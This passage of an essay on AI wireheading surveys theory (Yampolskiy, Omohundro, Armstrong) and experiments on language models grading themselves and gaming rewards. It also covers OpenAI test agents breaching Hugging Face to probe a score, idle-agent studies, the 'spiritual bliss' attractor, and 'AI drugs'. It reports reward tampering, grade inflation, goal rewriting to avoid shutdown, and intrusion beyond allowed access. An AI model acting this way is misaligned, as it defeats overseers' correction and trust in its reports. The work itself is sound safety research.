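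Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument, the claim that an agent would form other goals before it knew anything about reward. A language model reads about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In 2025 he considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce it spontaneously.

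Some critics go further and say that his argument covers only a narrow class of learning algorithms, and that an agent able to generalise well will notice that all its tasks involve reward. Turner had partly anticipated this. He agreed that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, but argued that it would strengthen an interest in the tasks themselves just as much. The answer depends on what trained systems do, so argument alone cannot settle it.

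Reward can also serve as evidence about what is valuable. In de Font Reaulx's model, a hidden quantity determines what is valuable to the agent, and reward signals are observations of that quantity. Other evidence can also change what an agent wants. A person who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories wants it less, without having received any new reward. An agent like this has a reason to distrust a signal it has forged. But an agent that learns its values from evidence may have an incentive to control which evidence it receives, as Everitt and Hutter's chess agent did when it lost on purpose.

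### Why Yampolskiy thought the problem unsolved

According to Yampolskiy, most researchers in the field agreed by 2013 that an agent able to predict the consequences of modifying itself would avoid wireheading. He thought they had underestimated how hard those consequences are to predict. In the thought experiment, Gandhi knows exactly what his pill does, but a real agent would not be told what a modification would do.

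Yampolskiy argued that an agent that judges changes to its reward function correctly 99 percent of the time would still go astray as soon as it was turned on, if it made trillions of decisions a second. This is an exaggeration, because few of those decisions would be about changing its own goals, and most mistakes would not make it withdraw into experience of its own making.

But the risk of error accumulates with each modification. If each one carries an independent 1 percent risk, an agent has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred without a mistake. To have a 90 percent chance of getting through a million, it would need an error rate of about one in ten million. An agent that understood this would probably change its goals rarely and test each change on a copy first.

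Yampolskiy also worried that an AI that fully understood its own design might decide that its real purpose was to fulfil goals in general, and then give itself an easy one. An agent with a definite goal has no reason to do this, because it would judge the easy goal by the one it already has. An agent whose goals are weak or vague would lose less by switching. Yampolskiy thinks people are similar, and suggests that those with a cause they wouldn't give up for anything are less likely to turn to drugs than those who drift from one activity to another.

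### When a rational agent rewrites its own goals

Omohundro himself made exceptions. Miller and colleagues list three situations in which he thought an agent might want to change its utility function:

- The agent cares about what form its utility function takes.
- The utility function takes up a lot of storage.
- Other agents can see the utility function and will respond to it.

An AI that wanted goals that were easy to satisfy could give itself such goals, so a preference about the form of its goals might lead directly to withdrawal. An AI that was short of memory might simplify its goals, with results that are hard to predict. To illustrate the effect on others, Omohundro imagines an agent that deters attacks by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off.

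Miller and colleagues develop this last possibility through a story about a paperclip maximiser. Its programmers become afraid of it and consider turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires.

The change can make sense even by the AI's original standard. Suppose the AI cares only about paperclips and would eventually make a million of them if left running. If it keeps its old goals, there is a 90 percent chance that the programmers will turn it off, so it expects to make 100,000. If it changes, it will certainly keep running but will spend half its resources on people, so it expects to make 500,000 and should therefore change.

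The AI could get more paperclips by actually changing its goals than by only acting as though it had, because the programmers respond to its goals as well as its behaviour. This holds only if the AI has to care how others treat it and they can see its utility function at least in part. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change.

Hacking the counter does not fit this pattern. Nobody would treat the chess machine better for valuing a number in its memory, so the change would only make it lose games. Most of the pressures in the paper would instead favor goals about dealing with others, such as keeping one's word and resisting blackmail. But by the same reasoning, an AI that values paperclips might rationally agree to become a harmless wirehead if a rival offered in return to make more paperclips than the AI could ever make alone.

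A series of changes can also end very badly even if each one looks good at the time. In another example from the paper, the paperclip maximiser allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and both agree to value the two products equally. They then meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while surrender would mean 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With equal weights of one half, war is worth 100 and surrender 150, so the former paperclip maximiser surrenders and comes to hate what it originally wanted.

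To prevent this, each time an AI changes its goals, it could add a clause forbidding any later change that would be worse by its earlier utility functions. The clause would also stop it from becoming inward-looking through a series of small bargains.

Miller and colleagues think that competition could eliminate almost all of an AI's original goals. They imagine many AIs with the same technology, all barely surviving and unable to agree on limits. An AI that shifts a little of its utility function from paperclips to being a good ally gains a slight advantage, so the others must do the same or die. The survivors might end up with nearly identical goals, having lost most of their original ones, but they would be about as far from withdrawal as an agent can get.

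### A module that games the agent's ratings

The discussion so far has treated the agent as a single unit. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, divides it into modules in *Superintelligence and wireheading*. One interprets evidence, another suggests plans and a third predicts their results. A valuing module rates those results, and a decision module chooses a plan. Armstrong asks what would happen if one module became much more capable than the rest.

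Sometimes a module would break down. If a prediction module with a rough model of human beings were given far more computing power, it might start identifying people everywhere and predict that rocks will answer questions. The AI would then be useless. But if the valuing module broke down in this way, the AI would still be competent and would pursue more or less random goals.

The decision module could cause a different problem. It chooses plans that get high ratings, and if it became very good at predicting the ratings, it might learn to manipulate them. Suppose an honest plan gets a rating of 7 at each of ten decisions, for a total of 70. A plan to tamper with the valuing module at the first decision gets only 3, because that module still holds the agent's own values and rates tampering as bad. But after the tampering every decision gets 10, so the total is 3 + 9 × 10 = 93. A decision module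 that maximises the total will tamper, and will then protect the altered valuing module so that the high ratings continue.

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked why anyone would train a decision module to raise future ratings when it only needs to pick the best plan now. A module that used only current ratings would choose a plan rated 7 over one rated 3 and would not interfere with the valuing module. The commenter added that other modules' plans to gain resources would still have to be submitted for valuation. These are good objections, and they suggest that the danger depends on how far ahead the decision module plans.

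Something similar did happen in Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program. According to Yampolskiy, Eurisko rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. This earned it a very high rating, although the program as a whole had not chosen to deceive itself.

### What goal preservation can block

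An agent could come to withdraw in three ways. It might want reward or pleasant inputs from the start, it might deliberately replace its outward goals with inward ones, or its goals might drift inward without its earlier self agreeing.

If an agent wants reward from the start, goal preservation won't stop it from taking the easiest route to reward. It makes the problem worse, because the agent will resist anyone who tries to give it goals about the outside world. The outcome in this case depends on how people design and train the agent, so Turner's argument matters more than Omohundro's.

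Goal preservation works best against the deliberate replacement of an agent's goals. An agent with clear goals about the outside world and a good model of itself will normally refuse to become a wirehead, though it might agree as part of a bargain or because it has misjudged the consequences.

An agent that wants to preserve its goals has a motive to resist drift, but it may not succeed. Yampolskiy observes that most people would refuse to let someone change their values directly but don't mind when advertising changes them gradually. Armstrong's decision module is a similar danger, because part of the agent can change the whole agent's values without the rest agreeing. Tomasik expects AIs to guard their goals better than people do, since they could store their goals digitally with error correction.

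Error correction would protect a written goal from damage, but it would do less for a goal spread through the connections of a neural network, which may shift whenever the network learns. It also wouldn't help an agent that discovered its goal made no sense. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants to maximise the number of souls in heaven and then concludes that heaven doesn't exist. Even if error correction kept that goal intact, the AI would still have to decide what to want next.

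An agent might also drift while trying to make its goals clearer. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro predicts that self-improving systems will want to express their goals as an explicit utility function. A machine that plays both chess and checkers, for example, has to decide how much each game matters. An agent with a slight liking for reward would also have to give that liking a numerical weight. As the parent example showed, a modest change in the weights can decide whether an agent plugs in.

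Tomasik thinks wireheading may not be very common, because simple agents usually don't know how to do it and sophisticated ones can see that it would defeat their goals. He gives no probability and calls his argument speculative. He has also heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves, so he says it may happen more often than abstract reasoning suggests.

### Would a wireheading system stall first?

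In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggest that a system that hijacks its own reward may never become superintelligent. They had in mind the reinforcement-learning agents of the time, which did not model themselves and so could not protect or improve their own hardware. If every reward-seeker had this limitation, Bach's theorem would apply to almost nothing, because any system that reached superintelligence would pursue something other than reward.

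But an agent can want reward and also understand itself, like Ring and Orseau's mortal reward-seeker, which defends its own code.

A stronger reason to expect stalling is that an agent might find the hack too early. Tomasik describes a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb for ever. It has all the light it seeks, so it has no reason to become cleverer.

A patient agent that has hacked its own reward could have a strong reason to keep improving itself. Suppose it receives the maximum reward of 1 per year, with a 99.9 percent chance each year that the signal will last another year, and that becoming more intelligent would raise that chance to 99.99 percent. The improvement raises the value of its future reward by less than 1 percent if its yearly discount factor is 0.9, but by about 82 percent if the factor is 0.999.

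Developers would also notice a system that had stalled. Yampolskiy points out that nobody would have a reason to pay for machines that only reward themselves. Developers would presumably replace such a system or fix it, as Lenat did when he put Eurisko's goals out of its reach. This would remove agents that hack their reward too soon, but agents that want reward and can't yet reach it would remain, since they would keep working and might keep improving.

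Competition has a similar effect. When Tomasik asked Schmidhuber in 2014 whether AIs were likely to wirehead, Schmidhuber replied that the ones that didn't would be the ones that survived. That may well be true while AIs have rivals, but we can't infer much from it about how many would turn inward if they could. Yampolskiy expects wireheading machines to stagnate and lose out, but he thinks a superintelligence is more likely to end up as a singleton, with no serious competitors. An AI that wanted reward could stay active while it had rivals and withdraw once it had none.

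## Trained agents that can raise their own reward

Bach's argument assumes that an AI wants reward, and Turner doubted that training usually produces such an AI. Researchers can test part of this by training a system, giving it access to the source of its reward, and seeing whether it keeps doing its task.

### Models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, ran a test of this kind on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They expected a model to wirehead under three conditions:

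- The model can influence the measurement that sets its reward.
- It keeps this influence from one round to the next.
- Manipulating the measurement goes on paying more than honest work does.

They proved that an ideal agent in this position would always manipulate the measurement. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 per round and honest work earns at most 0.8. Whatever the agent does now, it can still give itself the maximum reward in every later round, so honest work now can't improve its later rewards. Manipulation therefore earns it at least 0.2 more, however much it values later rewards.

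The models had three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An outside measure scored every answer. For summaries, this was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference version. After each round, the training algorithm made the model's output more likely if the reward was above its recent average and less likely if it was below. Each run lasted 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples five times.

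Africa and Ting compared three arms:

- **Control:** the model only answered, and the outside score was its reward.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the outside score was still its reward.
- **Self-grading:** the model's grade was its reward.

The honest and self-grading arms used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the grade's control over the reward.

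The effect was strongest on summaries. When Llama's own grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed near 0.05. In the control arm, the same model's outside score was about 0.20. So Llama gave itself almost full marks for summaries much worse than the ones it could have learned to write.

Grade inflation, meaning the average self-grade minus the average outside score, reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work on an ambiguous task has a lower expected reward, which makes guaranteed full marks more attractive. The gap may also arise because film reviews leave less room for inflation. A model that judges 80 percent of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time.

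On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about three-quarters of its sums right. Correct answers earned no reward in the self-grading arm, so Mistral probably kept a skill that training did nothing to weaken. Africa and Ting think instead that capable models may treat correct answers and high grades as two sources of reward.

When the grade no longer set the reward, inflation almost disappeared on arithmetic and film reviews, but on summaries it fell only from 0.92 to about 0.55. Control over the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries. The other 0.55 was present without any incentive to inflate, though some of it may be a difference of scale, since a good summary worded differently from the reference gets a low ROUGE score.

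These results show that training can make a model behave like a wirehead but, for the reason Turner gave, they don't show that the model wants reward. A better test of motive would be whether a model that has learned to exploit one reward looks for a way to exploit another. An earlier experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), cited in Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), gives some evidence that this can happen. Language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward.

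Africa and Ting tested only small models with a very simple way to cheat. They caution that larger models might resist grade inflation or hide it better. A model that understood its situation might also inflate its grades when they had no effect on reward, for example to persuade its developers to deploy it.

### Other scores that a model can influence

A model can also score itself without writing down a grade. In one common method, it answers the same question many times and gets a reward for each answer that matches the majority. This works at first, because correct answers tend to recur more often than any particular mistake. But the model can get full reward by giving the same answer to every question.

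*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that when a model was trained for too long on a reward it assigned itself, the reward suddenly jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model gave 0 as its final answer to a chemistry problem and a mechanics problem and received full reward for both, although its working contained the right answers. For example, it had calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. This resembles Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which can falsify its reward and still observe the rest of the world accurately.

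The score may also come from another AI. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, while a second model judges the predictions. The first model could learn to add praise for itself to its predictions, which raised its score without making them more accurate. The developers countered this partly by basing some of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't influence.

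Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in a small text world with something close to a delusion box. The agent's job is to water tomatoes, but it can step on a tile that makes every tomato look watered. The reward it observes depends on how the tomatoes look, while a hidden score counts those that are actually wet. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both, so it gained nothing from the tile.

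GPT-5-mini's scores are consistent with an agent exploiting its own observations, but they are weak evidence that it meant to. Çağatan and Zhao gave the models the map and a list of available actions without explaining the goal or the reward, so GPT-5-mini may have stepped on the tile without understanding the tile's effect. Its observed reward was also far below the maximum of about 55, so it was far from exploiting the tile fully.

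### A need the agent can reset

In all the cases so far, cheating could earn at least as much reward as honest work. Metoyer asked what would happen if the designers capped the reward for cheating, so that an agent would earn more by finishing its task.

He modelled the reward on bodily needs. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little with every step and falls when the agent satisfies it. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive has fallen, so a rise in drive gives a negative reward.

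This rule caps the agent's total reward at 0.75 per episode. The agent earns that much if the drive falls from 0.75 to 0. If all three needs then grow to 0.1, the drive rises to 0.03 and the agent loses 0.03. Resetting the needs earns back the same 0.03, so repeating the cycle adds nothing to the total.

Metoyer used two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In KeyCorridor, it uses a key to reach a ball and picks up the ball. Completing either task earns a separate reward of up to 1, depending on how quickly the agent finishes. In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero without a penalty.

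He trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. An agent's policy gives each available action a probability. After the agent acts for a while, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for those that turned out worse. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in a single update, so that one lucky batch of experience can't undo everything the agent has learned.

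The free reset kept almost all the agents from learning their tasks. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents learned the task without the reset action, but only 2 of 80 did with it. In KeyCorridor, 20 of 20 learned it without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

The agents that failed were not following the best strategy for their reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found that the best routes reset the needs once or twice and then completed the task. With later rewards discounted by 1 percent per step, these routes were worth at least 1.46. The DoorKey agents with the reset action earned a total of about 0.7, less than half as much.

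Most of the agents still chose almost at random among their seven actions. The agents did not press the reset compulsively, the way Olds's rats pressed their lever. When the needs grew slowly, they used the reset on about 6 to 10 percent of steps, less than the 14 percent expected by chance, and when the needs grew faster, they used it on about 19 to 27 percent. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. Metoyer's summary is that PPO failed to learn the task, which is more cautious than saying that it learned to wirehead.

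Without a reset action, the same satiation reward helped the agents learn. In one DoorKey setting, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the task reward alone, and all 20 learned it with the satiation reward added. Much of this benefit probably came from rewarding useful steps such as picking up the key. When the agents could also reset their needs, only 1 of 20 succeeded, fewer than with the task reward alone.

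Metoyer then charged the agents for each reset in that DoorKey setting:

| Price per reset | Agents that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The result at 0.1 surprised him, because he had predicted that most agents would keep resetting their needs and that only about 3 of 20 would learn the task. Seven of the 20 still used the reset at least once per episode on average, but this no longer stopped them from finishing. They learned more slowly than agents without a reset action.

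The penalty probably worked by discouraging frequent resets. An agent that acts at random for a full DoorKey episode of 640 steps resets its needs about 91 times. At 0.1 per reset, it would lose 9.1, far more than the 0.75 it can gain. At 0.01 per reset, it would lose only 0.91, and it could avoid most of that by resetting less often.

### Why the ceiling did not prevent wireheading

A ceiling on reward would deter an agent that compared whole strategies, because the comparison would show that completing the task was worth more. PPO instead adjusts the agent's behaviour according to the consequences of whatever the agent happens to try, so the agent can settle into a poor strategy long before it has learned a better one.

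Metoyer offers an explanation that he has not tested. An agent that acts at random resets its needs so often that it probably earns almost the whole 0.75 before it has learned anything. It still lacks the reward for finishing the task, which it rarely does by chance. Meanwhile, resets supply a steady stream of small rewards. In the setup he mostly used, PPO rescales the results in each batch of experience to a standard spread, and the frequent resets may then obscure the occasional success.

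The training records fit this account. Of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset action, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of two million steps. Of those 79, 77 still failed to learn the task, and only 7 of the 77 made real progress before their success rate fell. Metoyer turned the rescaling off, but then the agents couldn't learn DoorKey even from the task reward alone, so the comparison didn't settle whether rescaling had caused the failures.

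Another possible cause is PPO's small bonus for varied behaviour. An agent that already has nearly all the satisfaction it can get may have little to gain by becoming less random. Metoyer did not vary this bonus, and he used only one learning algorithm and two simple worlds.

The agents could also get stuck without touching their reward channel. When the needs grew quickly and there was no reset action, many DoorKey agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again to satisfy their need to grasp objects. Their other two needs stayed close to the maximum, and they did far worse than if they had finished the task. Çağatan and Zhao describe a similar trap in language models, which settled on the first strategy that earned reward and never discovered a safer one. In one of their worlds, though, the bad strategy earned more of the reward that the model was trained on.

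Greater capability could make wireheading more likely or less likely, depending on what the agent is rewarded for. A more capable agent should come closer to the best strategy, and in Metoyer's worlds the best strategy includes doing the job. His results therefore don't show that a superintelligence with a bounded reward would abandon its task. In the self-grading experiment, the best strategy for getting reward is to give itself full marks and ignore the task.

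None of these agents had to do anything to keep its ability to raise its own reward. A model could write a high grade in a few characters, and the reset was always one of the seven actions. Nobody tried to take either away, and the researchers supplied the electricity. The experiments therefore bear on whether an agent would come to prefer raising its own reward to doing its task. They don't measure how much such an agent would take from others, because these agents had nothing to gain from more energy, territory or security.

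### A score that led outward

An agent that cares about a score may have to act outside its own surroundings to influence that score. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests, some of which were impossible to solve.

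Hugging Face described the attack as an attempt to cheat by an agent that had worked out where the solutions might be, in an account reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than steal answers.

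On either account, the agents entered another company's computers because they were interested in a score. This is the opposite of withdrawal, although the score was only a number. Llama could raise its reward by writing a higher grade, but these agents faced a scoring system that they didn't control or fully understand.

Mother Jones reports that individual agents accepted failure on their own tests to help the group, which an agent pursuing only its own score would not do. The investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to analyse the records, and they could not be sure they would have noticed deception. OpenAI was not testing what its agents would do with secure control of the scoring system, so we can't tell from the incident whether they would then have left everyone else alone.

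## Language models left without a task, or offered inputs they prefer

In every experiment described so far, the system had a task to do or a score to raise. Other researchers have studied language models after training, when nothing a model writes earns it a reward. They left some models alone with no task, let two copies of a model talk freely, and searched for inputs that a model would choose over almost anything else. If language models have a general tendency to turn inward, these experiments are a good place to look for it.

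### Eighteen agents with nothing to do

A chatbot normally stops once it has answered. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, built agents that kept running because the software called them again after each response and returned that response as a private note to themselves. An agent could keep notes in a searchable memory and message a human operator, but it couldn't run programs or act on anything outside the conversation. According to its instructions, it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

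Szeider used six models from four companies and ran each one three times, for ten cycles per run. He sorted the 18 runs by what the agents chose to do:

| Model | Worked on a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
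| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **7** |

One o3 agent reviewed what it knew about ant colonies and designed a search algorithm in which ants leave repellent trails as well as attractive ones. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, so it spent its last cycle checking the code by reasoning through it and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes instead and described the failed prediction as an exciting discovery. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, and applied it to its own identity.

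In 11 of the 18 runs, the agents made themselves their main subject. But the six agents built on OpenAI's models never did, so not every capable language model does this when left alone. How each company trains its models seems to matter a great deal.

The set-up also nudged the agents towards introspection. The instructions described the agent as autonomous and "designed for continuous exploration", with a lasting memory and an existence divided into cycles. An agent given this description of its strange circumstances, but no task or internet access, had few subjects more obvious than itself. The operator's replies sometimes added to this effect. When the Opus agent asked how one could win the game it thought they were playing, the operator replied that the game wasn't infinite because he was mortal, and the agent then concluded that scarcity creates meaning.

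The consistency between runs is also less impressive than it looks. Szeider set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, between 0 and 0.2. At such low settings, three runs with the same instructions are likely to resemble each other.

Szeider thinks the agents were reproducing patterns from text written by people, and another of his tests supports this. He had each model continue all 18 histories, including those written by other models, and rate its own experience from 1, for none at all, to 10, for something as rich as a human mind. Grok's ratings averaged 1.0 when it continued Grok's histories and 9.3 when it continued Sonnet's, so its account of its own inner life depended almost entirely on the text in front of it. GPT-5's ratings depended less on the text and never averaged more than 3.7 for any model's histories.

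None of the agents asked for more capabilities, complained about the limits of their tools or tried to keep running after the session ended. They could have asked the operator for more, so this is some evidence that they weren't seeking it. But the agents ran for only ten cycles, faced no threats and had no means of acquiring anything themselves, so a withdrawn agent inclined to secure its power supply would have had little opportunity to show it.

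### Two copies in conversation

A model can also appear to withdraw when it talks to a copy of itself. According to *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), Anthropic described this behaviour in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on how the company had tested the model. When copies of Claude talked to each other, they drifted towards profuse gratitude and then towards increasingly abstract spiritual or meditative language. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points.

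Lopez-Sola and colleagues tried the same thing with seven models, five times each. The same instructions gave both copies complete freedom to explore any topic and asked them to engage authentically. Each conversation opened with "Hello!" and ran for 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read each transcript and placed it in one of six phases. The phases run from introductions through gratitude and meditative language to "symbolic compression", where the messages shrink to a few words or symbols. The last two phases counted as spiritual bliss.

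Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. By the end, the two copies of Gemini were sending each other the single word "Presence", and the copies of Qwen were exchanging lines such as "Forever in the quiet." The other three models, Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly stayed in the earlier phases. So some models from other companies also reach this state, and at least one of Anthropic's models doesn't tend towards it.

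The measurement has some weaknesses. Sonnet judged its own conversations as well as other models'. Also, two polite speakers who had said goodbye but had to keep replying until message 60 would probably send short, repetitive messages too. To address this second problem, Lopez-Sola and colleagues accepted the final phase only if a conversation had already spent some time in the phase of gratitude or beyond, and otherwise moved it to an earlier phase.

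Feedback between similar speakers explains much of the drift. Each message is the prompt for the next, and both speakers have the same tendencies. Suppose each reply is 10 percent more effusive than the message it answers. After 30 replies, the conversation is about 17 times as effusive as when it began (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17). If the other speaker instead toned each message down by 10 percent, the two tendencies would roughly cancel, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

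Some conversations between models that mostly stayed out of bliss also got stuck, which supports this explanation. In one, two copies of Grok became absorbed in what seems to be an invented lawsuit over a flood. Message after message began "Let's stay inside the flood docket" and moved on to the next hearing or appeal. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a poem, turned it into a myth and ended up explaining to each other how to format a PDF. Feedback can apparently trap a conversation in almost any subject, and the model's training influences which one. Models that developers have trained to be warm and agreeable would naturally tend toward gratitude and talk of deep connection.

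A task can keep a model out of the attractor. All five of DeepSeek's ordinary conversations ended in spiritual bliss, while none of the three that had the same instructions but opened with an arithmetic problem did. Three conversations are very few, but they are some evidence against the idea that the model was waiting for a chance to escape into meditation, since it did so only when it had nothing else to talk about.

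The models were also easy to bring back to ordinary tasks. Lopez-Sola and colleagues put each finished conversation into the model's context, then gave it survey questions and requests for help, some of them harmful. Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more of the harmless requests than before, and both became more likely to handle the harmful ones safely. The researchers don't attribute this to bliss in particular, because the conversations that reached bliss came mostly from different models than the conversations that didn't. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 would not go back to answering the worldview questions. It declined all 42 after its conversation, and it had mostly stayed out of the spiritual phases.

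An agent that valued bliss for its own sake would have reason to resist interruption, as Ring and Orseau's mortal reward-seeker resists changes to its code. But these models moved on as soon as someone asked them a question.

### Measuring what a model prefers

*AI Wellbeing* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, tried to find out whether models like what they are doing, which the two studies above did not test. It measured what it calls functional wellbeing, defined by behaviour that would indicate that things were going well or badly for a being with clear moral status, such as a person. This definition leaves open whether the model feels anything.

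Williams (2026) describes the method in *Do bots feel bad?*. The researchers put two conversations into a model's context, laid out as if the model had taken part in both. One might be a request for help with a poem and the other an attempt to talk the model into breaking its rules. They then asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They tested 56 models on many such pairs, using images and sounds as well as text.

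From the answers they estimated a utility for each experience, using a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced for human judgements. It assumes that the value a model puts on an experience varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability that it chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. If A has a mean of 1.5, B has a mean of 0.5 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose A about 76 percent of the time. When a single set of numbers predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent. The larger models were more coherent than the smaller ones.

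Choices like these only show which experience ranks higher, and the lower one might still be good. So the researchers also estimated a zero point between good and bad experiences. On the Center for AI Safety's published scale, intellectual and creative work scores +1.32, tedious tasks score −0.33 and attempts to make the model break its rules score −1.63. Larger models were consistently less happy than smaller ones from the same family.

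To check the result, the researchers asked models to rate how happy each experience had made them on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between these ratings and the choices was 0.47, so one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.47² ≈ 0.22). The correlation was higher in more capable models. The researchers also trained simple programs to read a model's internal activity before anyone asked it a question. In twelve models whose weights are public, these programs predicted choices with 82.9 percent accuracy, compared with 84.6 percent for the utilities fitted to the choices themselves.

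So the preferences are not just noise from forcing a model to pick A or B. Williams accepts this but argues that a model can have a preference without being in a pleasant state. The model may be judging which conversation is more valuable, without any state of its own being better or worse. Or it may be tracking how the character it plays would feel, as an actor keeps track of a character's pain. In research at Anthropic that fits this last possibility, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions internally but uses the same representations for the assistant it plays, the user and characters in stories.

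Withdrawal depends on whether a model would act to obtain such a state. An animal in a pleasant state normally tries to prolong or repeat it. Williams finds much weaker evidence that language models do this than that they have such states.

Another experiment he discusses shows what such a state might look like inside a model. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained a small model to navigate a maze described in text, with rewards on some squares and penalties on others. They found a pattern of internal activity that tracked whether the model was succeeding, both in the maze and on unrelated questions. When they strengthened the pattern, the model reported more confidence in its answers and backtracked less. A model that could strengthen the pattern itself would have something close to a delusion box, because it could register success without succeeding. In this experiment, however, the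 researchers strengthened the pattern, and the model could neither do so itself nor choose whether it happened.

### Inputs built to be preferred

The Center for AI Safety then asked what a model would like most. It calls the results euphorics, and sometimes "AI drugs". They come in three forms:

- **Text:** reinforcement learning trains a system to write descriptions that the target model will choose in a hypothetical comparison.
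- **Images:** an algorithm works out how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's choice, changes the pixels accordingly, and repeats this many times.
- **Soft prompts:** the same kind of search works directly on the lists of numbers that a model normally receives in place of words.

The text that Qwen 2.5 72B preferred describes a pleasant afternoon, with sunlight through leaves, children laughing, fresh bread and "soft grass beneath bare feet". Some of these pleasures require a body, which a language model doesn't have. The text reads like a summary of what people have written about contentment, so training on human writing is probably a large part of the explanation. If the model had preferences of its own that people don't share, the search could have found them, but it found familiar human pleasures.

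The images look like static to a person, but the models that prefer them describe kittens, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, or a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden with deer. They may work in a similar way to the carefully chosen noise that, when added to an image, has long been able to make a classifier mistake one object for another. An optimiser that searches for whatever wins a comparison may find something the model values or a flaw in how the model makes comparisons, and the search does not distinguish between the two.

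The Center replies that the euphorics, though optimised only to win forced choices, also made the models rate their own happiness higher and write more cheerfully. It takes this as evidence that the different measures reflect a single underlying property. The result does rule out an exploit that affects only the choice between A and B. It doesn't rule out one that changes what the model thinks it sees, because a model that mistakes static for kittens could also be expected to write more cheerfully and rate itself happier. The euphorics did not make the models less capable, which suggests that they don't work by disrupting the models' processing in general.

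The euphoric is in effect a delusion box that someone else operates, since the model does not design the input or arrange to receive it. The Center proposes euphorics as a practical way to make AIs happier, so an AI that withdrew this way would depend on people, much as Olds's rats did.

### Euphorics against lives and cures

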